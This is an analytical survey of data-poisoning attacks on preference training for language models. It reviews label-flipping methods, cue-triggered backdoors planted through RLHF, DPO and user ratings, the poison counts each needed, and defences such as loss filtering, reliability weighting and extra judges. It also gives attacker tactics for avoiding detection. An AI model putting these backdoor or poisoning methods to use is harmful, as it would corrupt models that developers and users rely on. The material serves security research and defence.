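The method, RankPoison, considers only pairs in which the preferred answer is the shorter one. It discards pairs whose two answers receive very different scores from a clean reward model, keeping no more than a quarter of the dataset, and then flips the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues use this filter to protect safety. The score gap equals the change in loss from a flip, so they use it to estimate how much each flip would disturb the original training.

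They tested RankPoison on LLaMA-7B, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, using a dataset of 330,000 safety comparisons. They flipped 5% of the labels, fitted a reward model and then trained the language model against it. The random control also used only pairs whose preferred answer was shorter. (The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether the control flipped 5% of the whole dataset or 5% of those pairs, which would have been a smaller attack.)

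| Labels flipped | Answers longer than the clean model's | Average length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63 | 7.4% |
| Random | 57% | 74 | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 73% | 86 | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without the filter | 82% | 116 | 16.7% |

RankPoison lengthened answers more than random flips did, even though its filter had removed the pairs on which the clean model was most confident. Lengthening answers therefore did not require flipping near-unanimous pairs.

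Without the filter, the answers became even longer. This could be because the clear-cut pairs had a larger effect, or because removing the filter also let the method choose pairs with bigger differences in length.

The rise in harmful answers is easier to interpret, because the clean model's gaps measured a preference for safe answers and flipping pairs with wide gaps weakens that preference. This agrees with what Shi and colleagues found when they flipped pairs with wide reward gaps. An attacker who wants longer answers without being noticed therefore has a reason to leave those pairs alone.

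In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that flipping 1% of the labels did not make answers longer, whether they chose the labels with RankPoison or at random. RankPoison worked only when they flipped at least 3%, and its effect fell when they flipped more than 5%, because they had to use more of the filtered pairs and could be less selective about length.

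The method also worked when the goal was to make the model use more exclamation marks. Flipping 5% of the labels to favour answers with more of them raised the share of the model's answers containing exclamation marks from 1.7% to 76%.

### Choosing pairs that resemble the target

The smallest share of flipped labels that succeeded was 0.3%, in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where the attack reached nearly 100% success on a safety task with LLaMA-7B.

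The attacker wants the reward model to rank particular targets, such as certain harmful answers, above or below the alternatives. The experiments tested two ways of choosing which pairs to flip. The first temporarily treats labels as adjustable numbers, estimates how changing them would affect the target's ranking after training, and converts the result back into whole flips. The second flips the pairs most similar to the target, measured by raw features, a network's internal representations, or reward.

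Neither kind worked better in every experiment. Wu and colleagues also tested simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations, where many attacks needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels. The similarity rule often performed about as well as the more complicated gradient method, and sometimes much better.

The 0.3% figure is hard to compare with those from the other attacks because the goal is much narrower. Moving a few targets up a ranking should take fewer flips than making a model less safe in general. The figure also isn't evidence that flipping clear-cut pairs works better, since neither method selects for them. A pair that closely resembles the target might be easy or hard for people to judge.

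Shi and colleagues cite the 0.3% result but did not include either method in their comparison, so it is unclear how similarity to a target would perform against reward gaps or safety features on the same data.

### Extreme pairs are not always unanimous

Suppose a user asks for a film recommendation and gets one answer of 30 words and another of 600. The answers differ greatly in length, but judges might well split evenly between them. An attacker who wants longer outputs could still find the pair very useful.

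A pair can also seem clear-cut to a human reader but have a low safety score. In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the label favours useful writing advice over a refusal. Most people would probably agree with that label. But the pair's safety score is −1.39 because the refusal activates features that usually go with safe answers, so flipping by safety score would leave the pair unchanged.

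| Study | How the attacker chose pairs | Compared with | Does it separate the target attribute from the score gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Highest safety score | Widest reward gap, random, GPT-4o-mini's scores | Yes, but without showing how far the lists overlap |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Widest DPO gap | Random, gradient direction | No |
| Rando and Tramèr | Widest reward gap | Random, a single topic | No |
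| Wang and colleagues | Largest length difference among narrow gaps | Random, no gap filter | Partly |
| Wu and colleagues | Gradients or similarity to the target | Each other | No, since neither rule looks for wide gaps |

None of these rules uses agreement between annotators. Two of the studies could not measure it because they used HH-RLHF, which has only one label per pair. At best, the experiments show what happens when an attacker flips pairs that are clear-cut according to a fitted model.

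A direct test would need several votes on every pair. Researchers could take a dataset such as MultiPref and match unanimous pairs with divided ones whose answers differ by similar amounts in length, safety and other features. They could then flip the majority labels in one group or the other and compare the models trained on each version. Without that matching, flipping unanimous pairs might do more damage only because their answers are more different.

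### Which votes decide a leaderboard?

Leaderboards have many votes on each competitor, so they offer another way to see whether lopsided comparisons matter more. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* estimated how much each vote on Chatbot Arena affected the Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check that the ranking had changed. Besides the two votes that decided first place, they looked for small sets of votes that would change which models made the top 3, 5, 10 or 20.

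| Part of the ranking | Votes removed | Which votes they were |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | A leading GPT-4 model's losses to much weaker models |
| Top 3 | 29 | One model's losses to various opponents |
| Top 5 | 3 | The fifth-placed model's wins against a leading GPT-4 model |
| Top 10 | 1 | The tenth-placed model's win over the eleventh |
| Top 20 | 1 | The 21st-placed model's loss to the model just below it |

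The votes that changed the top 1 and top 5 were upsets, but the single votes that changed the top 10 and top 20 came from matches between models with neighbouring ranks. The size of one upset is also uncertain, because the paper ranks the weaker model, Vicuna-13b, 43rd in one place and 22nd in another.

The researchers used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, to compare the answers behind the two votes that decided first place. Both times, it rated the answer the voter had rejected as clearly better. These look like clear-cut pairs with unusual labels, at least to this one model.

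Removing just two votes was enough to change the leader largely because its lead was so narrow. When the researchers excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals. Without the models ranked second to fifth, it took 63. Removing votes at random was much less effective than selecting them carefully. Random removal of 1% of the votes, or about 575, left the leader in place in 77 of 100 trials.

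Other leaderboards were more robust. On MT-bench, where mostly graduate students judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The researchers suggest that expert judges and better questions may explain the difference.

Targeting upsets helps an attacker who removes votes, but not one who flips them. Removing a loss by a model that had a 95% chance of winning has almost twice the direct effect of removing a loss from an even contest. Flipping a vote has the same direct effect whether or not the result was an upset.

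## How little poisoned preference data has been enough to change a language model?

An attacker who writes new preference pairs, or adds a signal to the prompts of existing ones, can teach a model something absent from the honest data, often a backdoor triggered by a cue in the prompt. Researchers have planted backdoors in DPO models by altering a few hundred pairs. Doing the same with RLHF has taken about two thousand, mainly because the attacker has to corrupt two models, one after the other.

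### Corrupting the reward model is the easy part

In 2023 Rando and Tramèr simulated an annotator who writes harmful prompts, ends each one with a secret word, and labels the more harmful answer as better. They used the harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table shows how often each poisoned reward model scored the harmless answer higher on held-out pairs.

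| Pairs altered | 7B, cue present | 7B, no cue | 13B, cue present | 13B, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 73.1% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| 0.5% (212) | 42.5% | 74.5% | 45.1% | 75.0% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 74.6% | 42.0% | 75.8% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 74.1% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 74.0% | 31.4% | 76.0% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 74.4% | 28.7% | 77.0% |
| 10% (4,253) | 27.2% | 74.1% | 28.4% | 75.2% |

The clean smaller model is right 73% of the time, so reversing all its judgements would lower its accuracy to about 27%. Altering 212 pairs causes about two thirds of that drop, and altering 5% of the pairs causes almost all of it. Accuracy without the cue hardly changes, so a developer who tests the reward model on ordinary comparisons sees nothing wrong.

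The language model was much harder to change than the reward models. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the poisoned reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, and compared its answers to 224 test prompts with and without the cue. For both sizes of model, the backdoor appeared only when the attacker had altered at least 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100. At 4%, the smaller reward model was already more than nine tenths of the way to complete reversal, but the language model did not pick up the backdoor.

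During PPO, the reward model scores only answers that the language model itself writes, which the attacker cannot label. If the language model has learned to refuse, it seldom writes a harmful answer, so the corrupted reward model seldom has one to reward.

Altering more pairs helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting the cue into more of the PPO prompts. The second effect depends on the developer using the same prompts for reward model training and PPO, an assumption Rando and Tramèr call crucial. With fresh prompts, the cue would probably never appear during PPO.

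Two changes brought the threshold down to 3%: running PPO for two passes through the prompts instead of one, and poisoning only conversations about a single harmful topic. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

### What the reward model has to choose from

The attack in *Best-of-Venom* uses no cue and aims to make the model mention a chosen company or group, favourably or unfavourably, in as many answers as possible. The researchers injected 2,000 poisoned pairs into 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF (4.6%), and separately 3,500 into SHP's 349,000 (1%). They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model and an 11-billion-parameter language model, both from Google's FLAN-T5 family.

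The researchers used best-of-N, a simpler method, instead of PPO. The language model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the language model on the highest-scoring answers. They repeated this three times.

The experiments tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities, two sentiments and two datasets. An attack counted as successful if mentions of the entity with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Eighteen attacks succeeded. On HH-RLHF, all six attempts to produce favourable mentions ended with the entity in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and five of those attempts ended at 3% or less.

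The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%. But almost 90% of the time, they preferred the attacker's answers to those that honest judges had chosen, even though their training data did not include this comparison. The damage to the language model was easier to see, because it sometimes mentioned the entity in answers to nearly every prompt, relevant or not.

Best-of-N also makes it easy to calculate how much a reward model depends on the language model. If a fraction $p$ of the language model's answers mention the entity, the chance that at least one of 32 does is

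$$1-(1-p)^{32}.$$

This is 3% when $p$ is 0.1%, 28% when $p$ is 1%, and 82% when $p$ is 5.3%. The 5.3% is the researchers' own threshold. Every attack succeeded if the language model mentioned the entity in more than that share of its answers when best-of-N began.

The language models reached such rates because the researchers had also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers, by adding the attacker's answers to its data. They conclude that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only with entities that the clean language model already mentions often. When the researchers poisoned only the fine-tuning data and gave the language model's answers to a clean reward model, it rarely chose one with the entity unless most of the answers contained it.

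### Why DPO can need less

Under DPO, the attacker's answer is already in the training data, so the language model doesn't have to generate it. Training directly raises the probability of that answer relative to the other answer in the pair. This is probably why, after five passes through the data, Pathmanathan and colleagues could make Llama 2 much more harmful with 212 altered pairs, a tenth of what Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO.

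Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared the two methods on newer models, Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They poisoned the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs or both, and measured how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's cue. The results below are for the smallest Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters), when a single attacker uses the same cue at every stage.

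| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Method | Harmful compliance when the cue is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | DPO | Near zero |
| None | 2% | DPO | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | DPO | Near 100% |
| 2% | None | PPO | Near zero |
| None | 5% | PPO | No meaningful effect |
| 2% | 5% | PPO | High |

Clean preference training removed the backdoor from the model's behaviour, but Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training only deactivates what the model learned in fine-tuning. Poisoned preference data can then reactivate the backdoor.

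The two columns of percentages have different bases. The first is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The second is a share of the preference pairs, so 2% is about 850 pairs. Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack on DPO as a better way to split a fixed budget, since poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs works faster than poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. But the combined attack changes about 450 examples and the other about 640, so the advantage is larger than their comparison suggests.

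The PPO rows also affect how to read the 5% threshold from 2023. Rando and Tramèr included the altered data in supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, and they state that the attack works without doing so. Sanderson and colleagues' attack on the reward model alone failed at 5%. The models and training settings differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but it is safest to treat 5% as the amount needed when the attacker can reach both supervised fine-tuning and reward model training.

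Even under DPO, a model may not write the answers it has learned to prefer. Training can widen the gap in probability between two answers by making the rejected one much less likely, while leaving the preferred one still too unlikely for the model to write.

Supervised fine-tuning leaves no such gap between what a model learns to prefer and what it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 2% to 10% of the fine-tuning examples for two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and their attacks succeeded at least 82% of the time. Training on the poisoned data also raised the models' scores on the benchmarks developers would use to judge them.

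An attacker may not need preference data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of malicious data can plant a backdoor in a model trained with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model.

### Do larger models resist better?

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. They ran two kinds of attack, both with a cue in the prompt:

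- In content injection, they rewrote the preferred answer so that it mentioned a chosen company, politician or political issue. They did this to 3% of HH-RLHF, or about 4,800 pairs.
- In alignment deterioration, they flipped labels to make the model worse at one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They did this to 5% of UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs.

Content injection raised the share of answers that mentioned the entity by an average of 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14B, but by less than one point in Yi-1.5-9B. Without the cue, most models behaved almost the same as models trained on clean data. With the cue, the injected content sometimes lowered the quality of the rest of the answer. Qwen-1.5-14B's answers had beaten the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, and this fell to 26–51%, depending on the entity.

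Size gave no reliable protection, as the Qwen-2.5 family shows.

| Parameters | Average rise in mentions of the entity (percentage points) | Average drop in the targeted quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5B | 29 | 23 |
| 3B | 16 | 27 |
| 7B | 31 | 28 |
| 14B | 78 | 31 |
| 32B | 54 | 33 |

The results for content injection are mixed, with the larger model slightly more resistant in the Yi-1.5 and Gemma-2 families. For alignment deterioration, the larger model lost more points in all six families that Fu and colleagues tested at more than one size, but larger models also started with higher scores. The proportional losses were close in the Qwen-2.5 family, where the smallest model's helpfulness score fell by 36 points from 46 (78%) and the 14-billion-parameter model's fell by 53 from 65 (82%).

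Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of how often the entity appeared rose in a straight line with the share. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their fitted lines suggest otherwise. For Llama 3 8B and one of the companies, the line is

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions and $r$ is the poisoned share. With no poison, this gives a frequency of 0.06%. It gives 0.07% at a share of 0.1%, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The frequency grows exponentially, so the first tenth of a per cent does very little and the last two percentage points do nearly all the work. (The line must also break down soon afterwards, since it passes 100% at a share of 5.2%.)

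Even these figures depend heavily on the cue. Using the same model, the same company and a 3% share of poisoned data, Fu and colleagues raised mentions of the company by 6 percentage points with one cue and by 97 with another. So no single percentage can describe how much poisoned data it takes to change a model.

A backdoor can also respond to cues that the attacker never included. When Fu and colleagues tied unhelpful answers to the year stated in the prompt, Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score fell from 63 to about 27 for the two poisoned years. It was also low, at 28 and 32, for the next two years, which were not in the data. *GREAT* (2025) designs RLHF backdoors to generalise to unseen cues.

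### Does the number or the share matter?

Most of these experiments use a fixed dataset size, so the number of poisoned pairs and their share of the data rise together. To separate the effects of the two, researchers have to change the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned pairs the same.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a cue. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and that number worked at every size, although the largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were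 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues tested poisoning in pretraining data and, in a second set of experiments, in supervised fine-tuning data, but not in preference labels. In the second set, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a cue was present. The number of poisoned examples the attack needed barely changed when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

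The same reason may well apply to preferences, because the clean data never contains the cue and so does little to teach the model how to respond to it. In the fine-tuning experiments, most of the added data was harmless instructions, which neither taught nor contradicted the backdoor. The fixed-feature analysis of injected pairs supports the same conclusion for features that no clean pair contains.

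Hillel and colleagues provide the closest test with preference feedback. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on upvotes and downvotes, including some upvotes for false financial headlines. Without poisoned ratings, the model picked the false headline in 34% of multiple-choice questions. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so in 73%. They find that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, and suggest that ordinary feedback cannot cancel these ratings because it is mostly about other things.

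Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion from a smaller comparison. Two passes of PPO with 3% of the pairs altered produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, even though the cue appeared more often (about 2,550 times versus 2,130). They take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, and the reward model trained with 3% was less thoroughly reversed to begin with, so the comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer collected more clean data.

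The poisoned share of the data should matter much more when an attacker wants to change a preference everywhere, without a cue, because every honest label on a similar question then counteracts the attack. A fixed number of poisoned pairs could plausibly create a backdoor regardless of dataset size, but could not plausibly weaken a preference that the rest of the dataset reinforces.

### Poisoning through ordinary ratings

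The users in Hillel and colleagues' experiments need less access than any other attacker here, because they can only prompt the model and rate its answers. Most of the tests used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single answers rated good or bad.

With 200 poisoned ratings in a dataset of 2,000, the model's rate of choosing a false statement about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. It chose false financial news 81% of the time and insecure code 53% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

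Multiple-choice questions make this attack look stronger than it is because they show the model the false answer. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model gave its original answers about the animal and the news, even after training on 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. One person would struggle to supply that many ratings unnoticed, and a developer would have to accept a dataset in which half the ratings were poisoned.

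By contrast, after only 200 poisoned ratings favoring insecure code, 60% of the model's solutions to open coding problems contained the vulnerability. The model could already write both secure and insecure versions, so the ratings only had to make the insecure one more common. This fits *Best-of-Venom*, where poisoning worked best when the model already produced some of the answers the attacker wanted.

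Hillel and colleagues also tried DPO and describe its effects as comparable to KTO's. That seems to overstate DPO's effects, because they report 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

Developers train deployed models on users' feedback, and some related incidents are public, though neither of the two below shows an attacker poisoning preference labels. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting offensive tweets after interactions with trolls. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Tay learned from what people wrote to it, not from comparisons between answers. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, or too eager to agree with and flatter its users, as a side effect of training. Hillel and colleagues cite this disclosure as an example of the risks of learning from feedback.

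A third example is smaller but shows more directly how preference data could be poisoned. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user responds positively after getting a model to bypass its safety training. If a developer automatically turned such reactions into labels, this conversation would become a poisoned example whether or not the user meant to change the model.

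### Which attacks go against a near-unanimous judgement?

Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all planted backdoors that make a model comply with plainly harmful requests, a result nearly everyone would object to. But people would agree less about some of the altered pairs. Rando and Tramèr, like Sanderson and colleagues, mostly picked pairs at random from HH-RLHF's harmlessness data, where even a reward model trained on clean data disagrees with about a quarter of the labels. The attack adds an exception to the model's strong preference for refusal but doesn't weaken that preference when the cue is absent.

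Most informed people would reject Hillel and colleagues' false headlines. Their insecure code is a less clear case, because it differs from the safe version by one setting and works just as well in normal use. A security specialist would reject it at once, but many other judges might see no reason to prefer either version.

For PoisonBench's alignment deterioration attack, Fu and colleagues chose pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored nearly equally overall but very differently on the target quality. In the helpfulness attack, the two answers averaged 14.4 and 14.2 overall, but 4.3 and 2.4 for helpfulness. The attack therefore contradicts a clear judgement about which answer is more helpful, but not one about which is better overall.

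An honest judge could have given many of the content-injection pairs in PoisonBench and *Best-of-Venom* the same label as the attacker. In PoisonBench, the attacker lightly edits the answer that the original judge preferred and pairs it with the one the judge rejected. An independent reward model gave the answers edited to mention one car company an average score of 59.5, compared with 55.3 for the rejected answers. Most of the injected pairs in *Best-of-Venom* also combine a fluent answer containing the target entity with one that a judge had already rejected.

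## Can altered labels be found?

Suppose a developer finds a label that marks advice to mix bleach with ammonia as better than a warning against it. Honest judges choose the warning 99% of the time, so the label came either from an honest dissenter or from an attacker. If the attacker has flipped 1% of all labels at random, the two explanations are equally likely. On a pair that splits honest judges evenly, the chance that the label was flipped is only 1%, whichever response it favors.

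### The odds that a surprising label is a flip

Let $p$ be the chance that an honest judge picks the usual winner, and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that the attacker has flipped. A contrary label can arise in two ways. Either the judge picked the usual winner and the attacker reversed the label, which has probability $\varepsilon p$, or the judge dissented and the attacker left the label alone, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)$. Bayes' rule gives

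$$P(\text{flip}\mid\text{contrary label})=\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p+(1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

| Labels flipped | 50% preference | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 5% | 32% | 84% | 98% |

A contrary label multiplies the odds of tampering by $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 at a 99% preference. One flip moves a pair's fitted score gap by an amount roughly proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 101 at the same preference. Near certainty, a flip therefore becomes more conspicuous at almost the same rate as its effect grows, in the cases where its effect grows at all.

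A concentrated attack is easier to detect. If an attacker can flip 1% of all labels and puts every flip in the tenth of the dataset where one response is preferred 99% of the time, 10% of the labels in that tenth are reversed. A label there that goes against the usual preference is then a flip 92% of the time. Flipping fewer labels makes the attack harder to detect, because a larger share of the contrary labels are honest disagreement.

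Even when half of the contrary labels are flips, removing all of them distorts the data. Suppose 10,000 pairs have a 99% preference and 1% of the labels are flipped. About 198 labels will then be contrary, of which 99 are flips and 99 are honest. Removing them all eliminates nearly every flip and only 1% of the honest labels, but that 1% is all the honest dissent that remained. The vote becomes 9,802 to 0, and the Bradley-Terry gap that fits it is infinite. The filtered data therefore overstates the preference, whereas the attack had understated it.

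Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on what any method can learn from one label per pair. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or honest beforehand, and the true score gap is $d$, even the best test is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

This is 1% at a gap of 4.6 and 45% at a gap of 0.2. To be sure of finding every flip among $n$ pairs, a developer needs every gap to be slightly larger than $\log n$. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that is about 12, which corresponds to a preference of 99.9994%. Real datasets contain many close pairs, so a developer can't expect to find every flip from one label per pair.

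### When the detector has learned from the attack

The calculation takes $p$ from an honest model. A developer usually has only the data that the attacker may have changed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs that differ only in whether the answer warns about a hazard, 990 labels favour the warning. If an attacker flips 90 of those, 900 labels favour the warning and 100 go against it. A model fitted to the altered labels predicts a 90% chance that the warning wins, and therefore about 100 contrary labels, which matches the data. Judges who really preferred the warning 90% of the time would have produced the same data. No test on these labels alone can distinguish tampering from real preference, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a small trusted dataset or a record of who supplied each label.

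Backdoors are harder to detect. If every pair containing the cue came from the attacker, a model trained on those pairs learns to predict the attacker's labels whenever the cue appears, so those labels have a low loss.

Softening is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement for a similar reason. Changing one label turns a 4–0 vote into 3–1, which four honest judges would often produce if 80% of all judges preferred the winning response.

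Luo and colleagues' own method faces this circularity. It fits the model to all the labels, then reduces the weight of labels that the fitted model contradicts and refits. This works only if the first fit points in roughly the right direction. Random flips mostly don't change the direction, but flips tied to an irrelevant feature of the answers can shift it. In simulations of such flips with skewed features, none of the methods that Luo and colleagues tested recovered the direction once 40% of the labels were wrong.

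### Filtering by loss or reward gap

The simplest filter is to train a model, sort the pairs by loss and remove those with the highest loss. Loss is high when the model confidently disagrees with the label, so this removes pairs with large negative score gaps. Flipping a pair's label changes the sign of its score gap but not the size. An attacker who flips the pairs with the widest gaps under a clean model is therefore flipping the ones that a defender with the same model could most easily detect.

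Luo and colleagues simulated this case by flipping labels only where the true gap was at least 3.5, which means a preference of at least 97%. Their method gives each pair a reliability weight, the estimated chance that the label reflects the true preference, and flags any pair whose weight is below 1. They compared it with trimming, which discards the pairs that fit worst; the mean-shift method, which gives each pair its own correction term and penalises large corrections; and PLC-DPO, which estimates whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie. The last two rows of the table come from a real language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, trained with DPO on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with random flips.

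| Method and data | Flips caught | Honest labels flagged | Share of flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability weights, simulated clear-cut flips | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Trimming, same data | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |
| PLC-DPO, same data | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Mean shift, same data | 99% | 35% | 19% |
| Reliability weights, language model, 10% flipped | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| Reliability weights, language model, 30% flipped | 30% | 13% | 50% |

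The simulations support the Bayes calculation. As Luo and colleagues raised the minimum gap for a flip from 1.5 to 4.5, the share of flips their method caught rose from 70% to 98%, and its flags became more accurate. Plain trimming did about as well, so a simple method seems to be enough when flips are clear-cut and the model has the right form.

But these conditions favored the detection methods. The simulated attacker flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, and every method used clean labels to choose its settings. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 55% of the flags would be correct if an attacker flipped 1% of labels, and only 11% would be correct if the attacker flipped 0.1%.

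The language model results are much weaker. With 10% of labels flipped, three quarters of the flags were false alarms, and with 1% flipped, the same detection and false-positive rates would make about 97% of them false. This isn't quite a fair test of whether near-unanimous flips are conspicuous, because Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random and many of those pairs must have been close. UltraFeedback also contains bad labels of its own, and flagging one of those counts as a false alarm. Still, the fitted gaps of a small language model seem to be a poor guide to which labels are wrong, though the flags were more accurate after the second pass through the data than after the first.

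Wu and colleagues, who made a reward model favour chosen answers by flipping 0.3% of its labels, tested several existing defences against their own attack:

- Loss filtering trains a model, removes the pairs with the highest loss and trains again. They let it remove one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped.
- Spectral outlier detection looks for examples that lie unusually far out along the main directions in which the data's representations vary.
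- Meta-Sift, a more elaborate way of picking out poisoned examples, needs repeated rounds of training, so they left it out of the language model tests as impractical.
- ALIBI doesn't look for poisoned examples. It randomises labels to limit the effect of each one and then corrects statistically for the noise it has added.

No defence tested on the language model safety task had a significant effect, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Outside that task, the ALIBI defence did better. With 10% of labels flipped in a product recommendation dataset, it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promote a product and about 40% for attacks that demote one. It also helped in two of three simulated robot tasks.

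Loss filtering probably failed on the safety task partly because Wu and colleagues chose pairs for their similarity to the target, so the flipped labels may not have had unusually high loss. The small size of the attack is another likely reason, since a filter limited to removing 0.45% of a noisy dataset can easily reach that limit by removing unaltered labels.

They also argue that people screening the data by hand can't reliably identify poisoned labels, since a strange label may reflect someone's real preference. This is a good argument about matters of taste, but a weaker one about safety questions such as whether to mix bleach and ammonia, where a preference for the dangerous answer is less likely to be sincere.

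### Asking more judges

Wu and colleagues recommend collecting several labels for every pair and taking the majority. The safety dataset in their experiments had about 330,000 pairs from 70 annotators, so four dishonest annotators could have supplied nearly 6% of the labels. If three randomly chosen annotators label each pair, the four dishonest ones would form a majority on only 0.7% of pairs, and five labels per pair would reduce that to 0.07%.

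The protection is strongest on near-unanimous pairs. If one of three judges is dishonest, that judge decides the majority label only when the other two disagree. They disagree on half of evenly split pairs, but on only 2% of pairs where 99% of judges prefer the same response. An attacker who wants to reverse a majority label would therefore do better with close pairs.

Tripling the number of labels triples the cost of labelling, so it is cheaper to relabel only the suspicious pairs. In the earlier example with 10,000 pairs, three fresh labels on each of the 198 contrary ones would take 594 judgements, compared with 30,000 for the full set. The developer still could not tell from the new votes whether the original label was a flip or an honest dissent. This may not matter for training, because the developer can keep all the votes and give the dissent its due weight.

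A developer who knows which annotator supplied each label can also combine the evidence about each annotator. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that Luo and colleagues relate to their own, gives each annotator a single reliability weight. Near-unanimous pairs are especially informative about that weight. An honest annotator who labels 100 pairs with a 99% preference gives one contrary label on average, and the chance of giving at least ten is below one in ten million. Someone who reverses a tenth of their labels gives about eleven. Each of those labels is weak evidence alone, but together they are close to conclusive if all honest annotators really share the 99% preference.

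Altered labels may not be found, because someone with unusual values, or an unusual reading of the instructions, can contradict the majority just as regularly as an attacker. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent, so asking them the same question twice would not expose the difference. It wouldn't expose a consistent attacker either.

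Ghafouri and colleagues also measured the effect of removing annotators. In two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, they dropped the annotators whose answers were least consistent. This changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency is biased in a particular direction, and they favour excluding answers that reflect no real preference. The same results suggest a risk in using security filters, which can change a dataset's harm ratings even if they remove no attackers.

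Anthropic checked its crowdworkers lightly for similar reasons. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers banned only a few people for very poor work. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking and filtering.

### Looking for labels that do harm

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* applies this to reward models by measuring the effect on a small validation set that the developer trusts:

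$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

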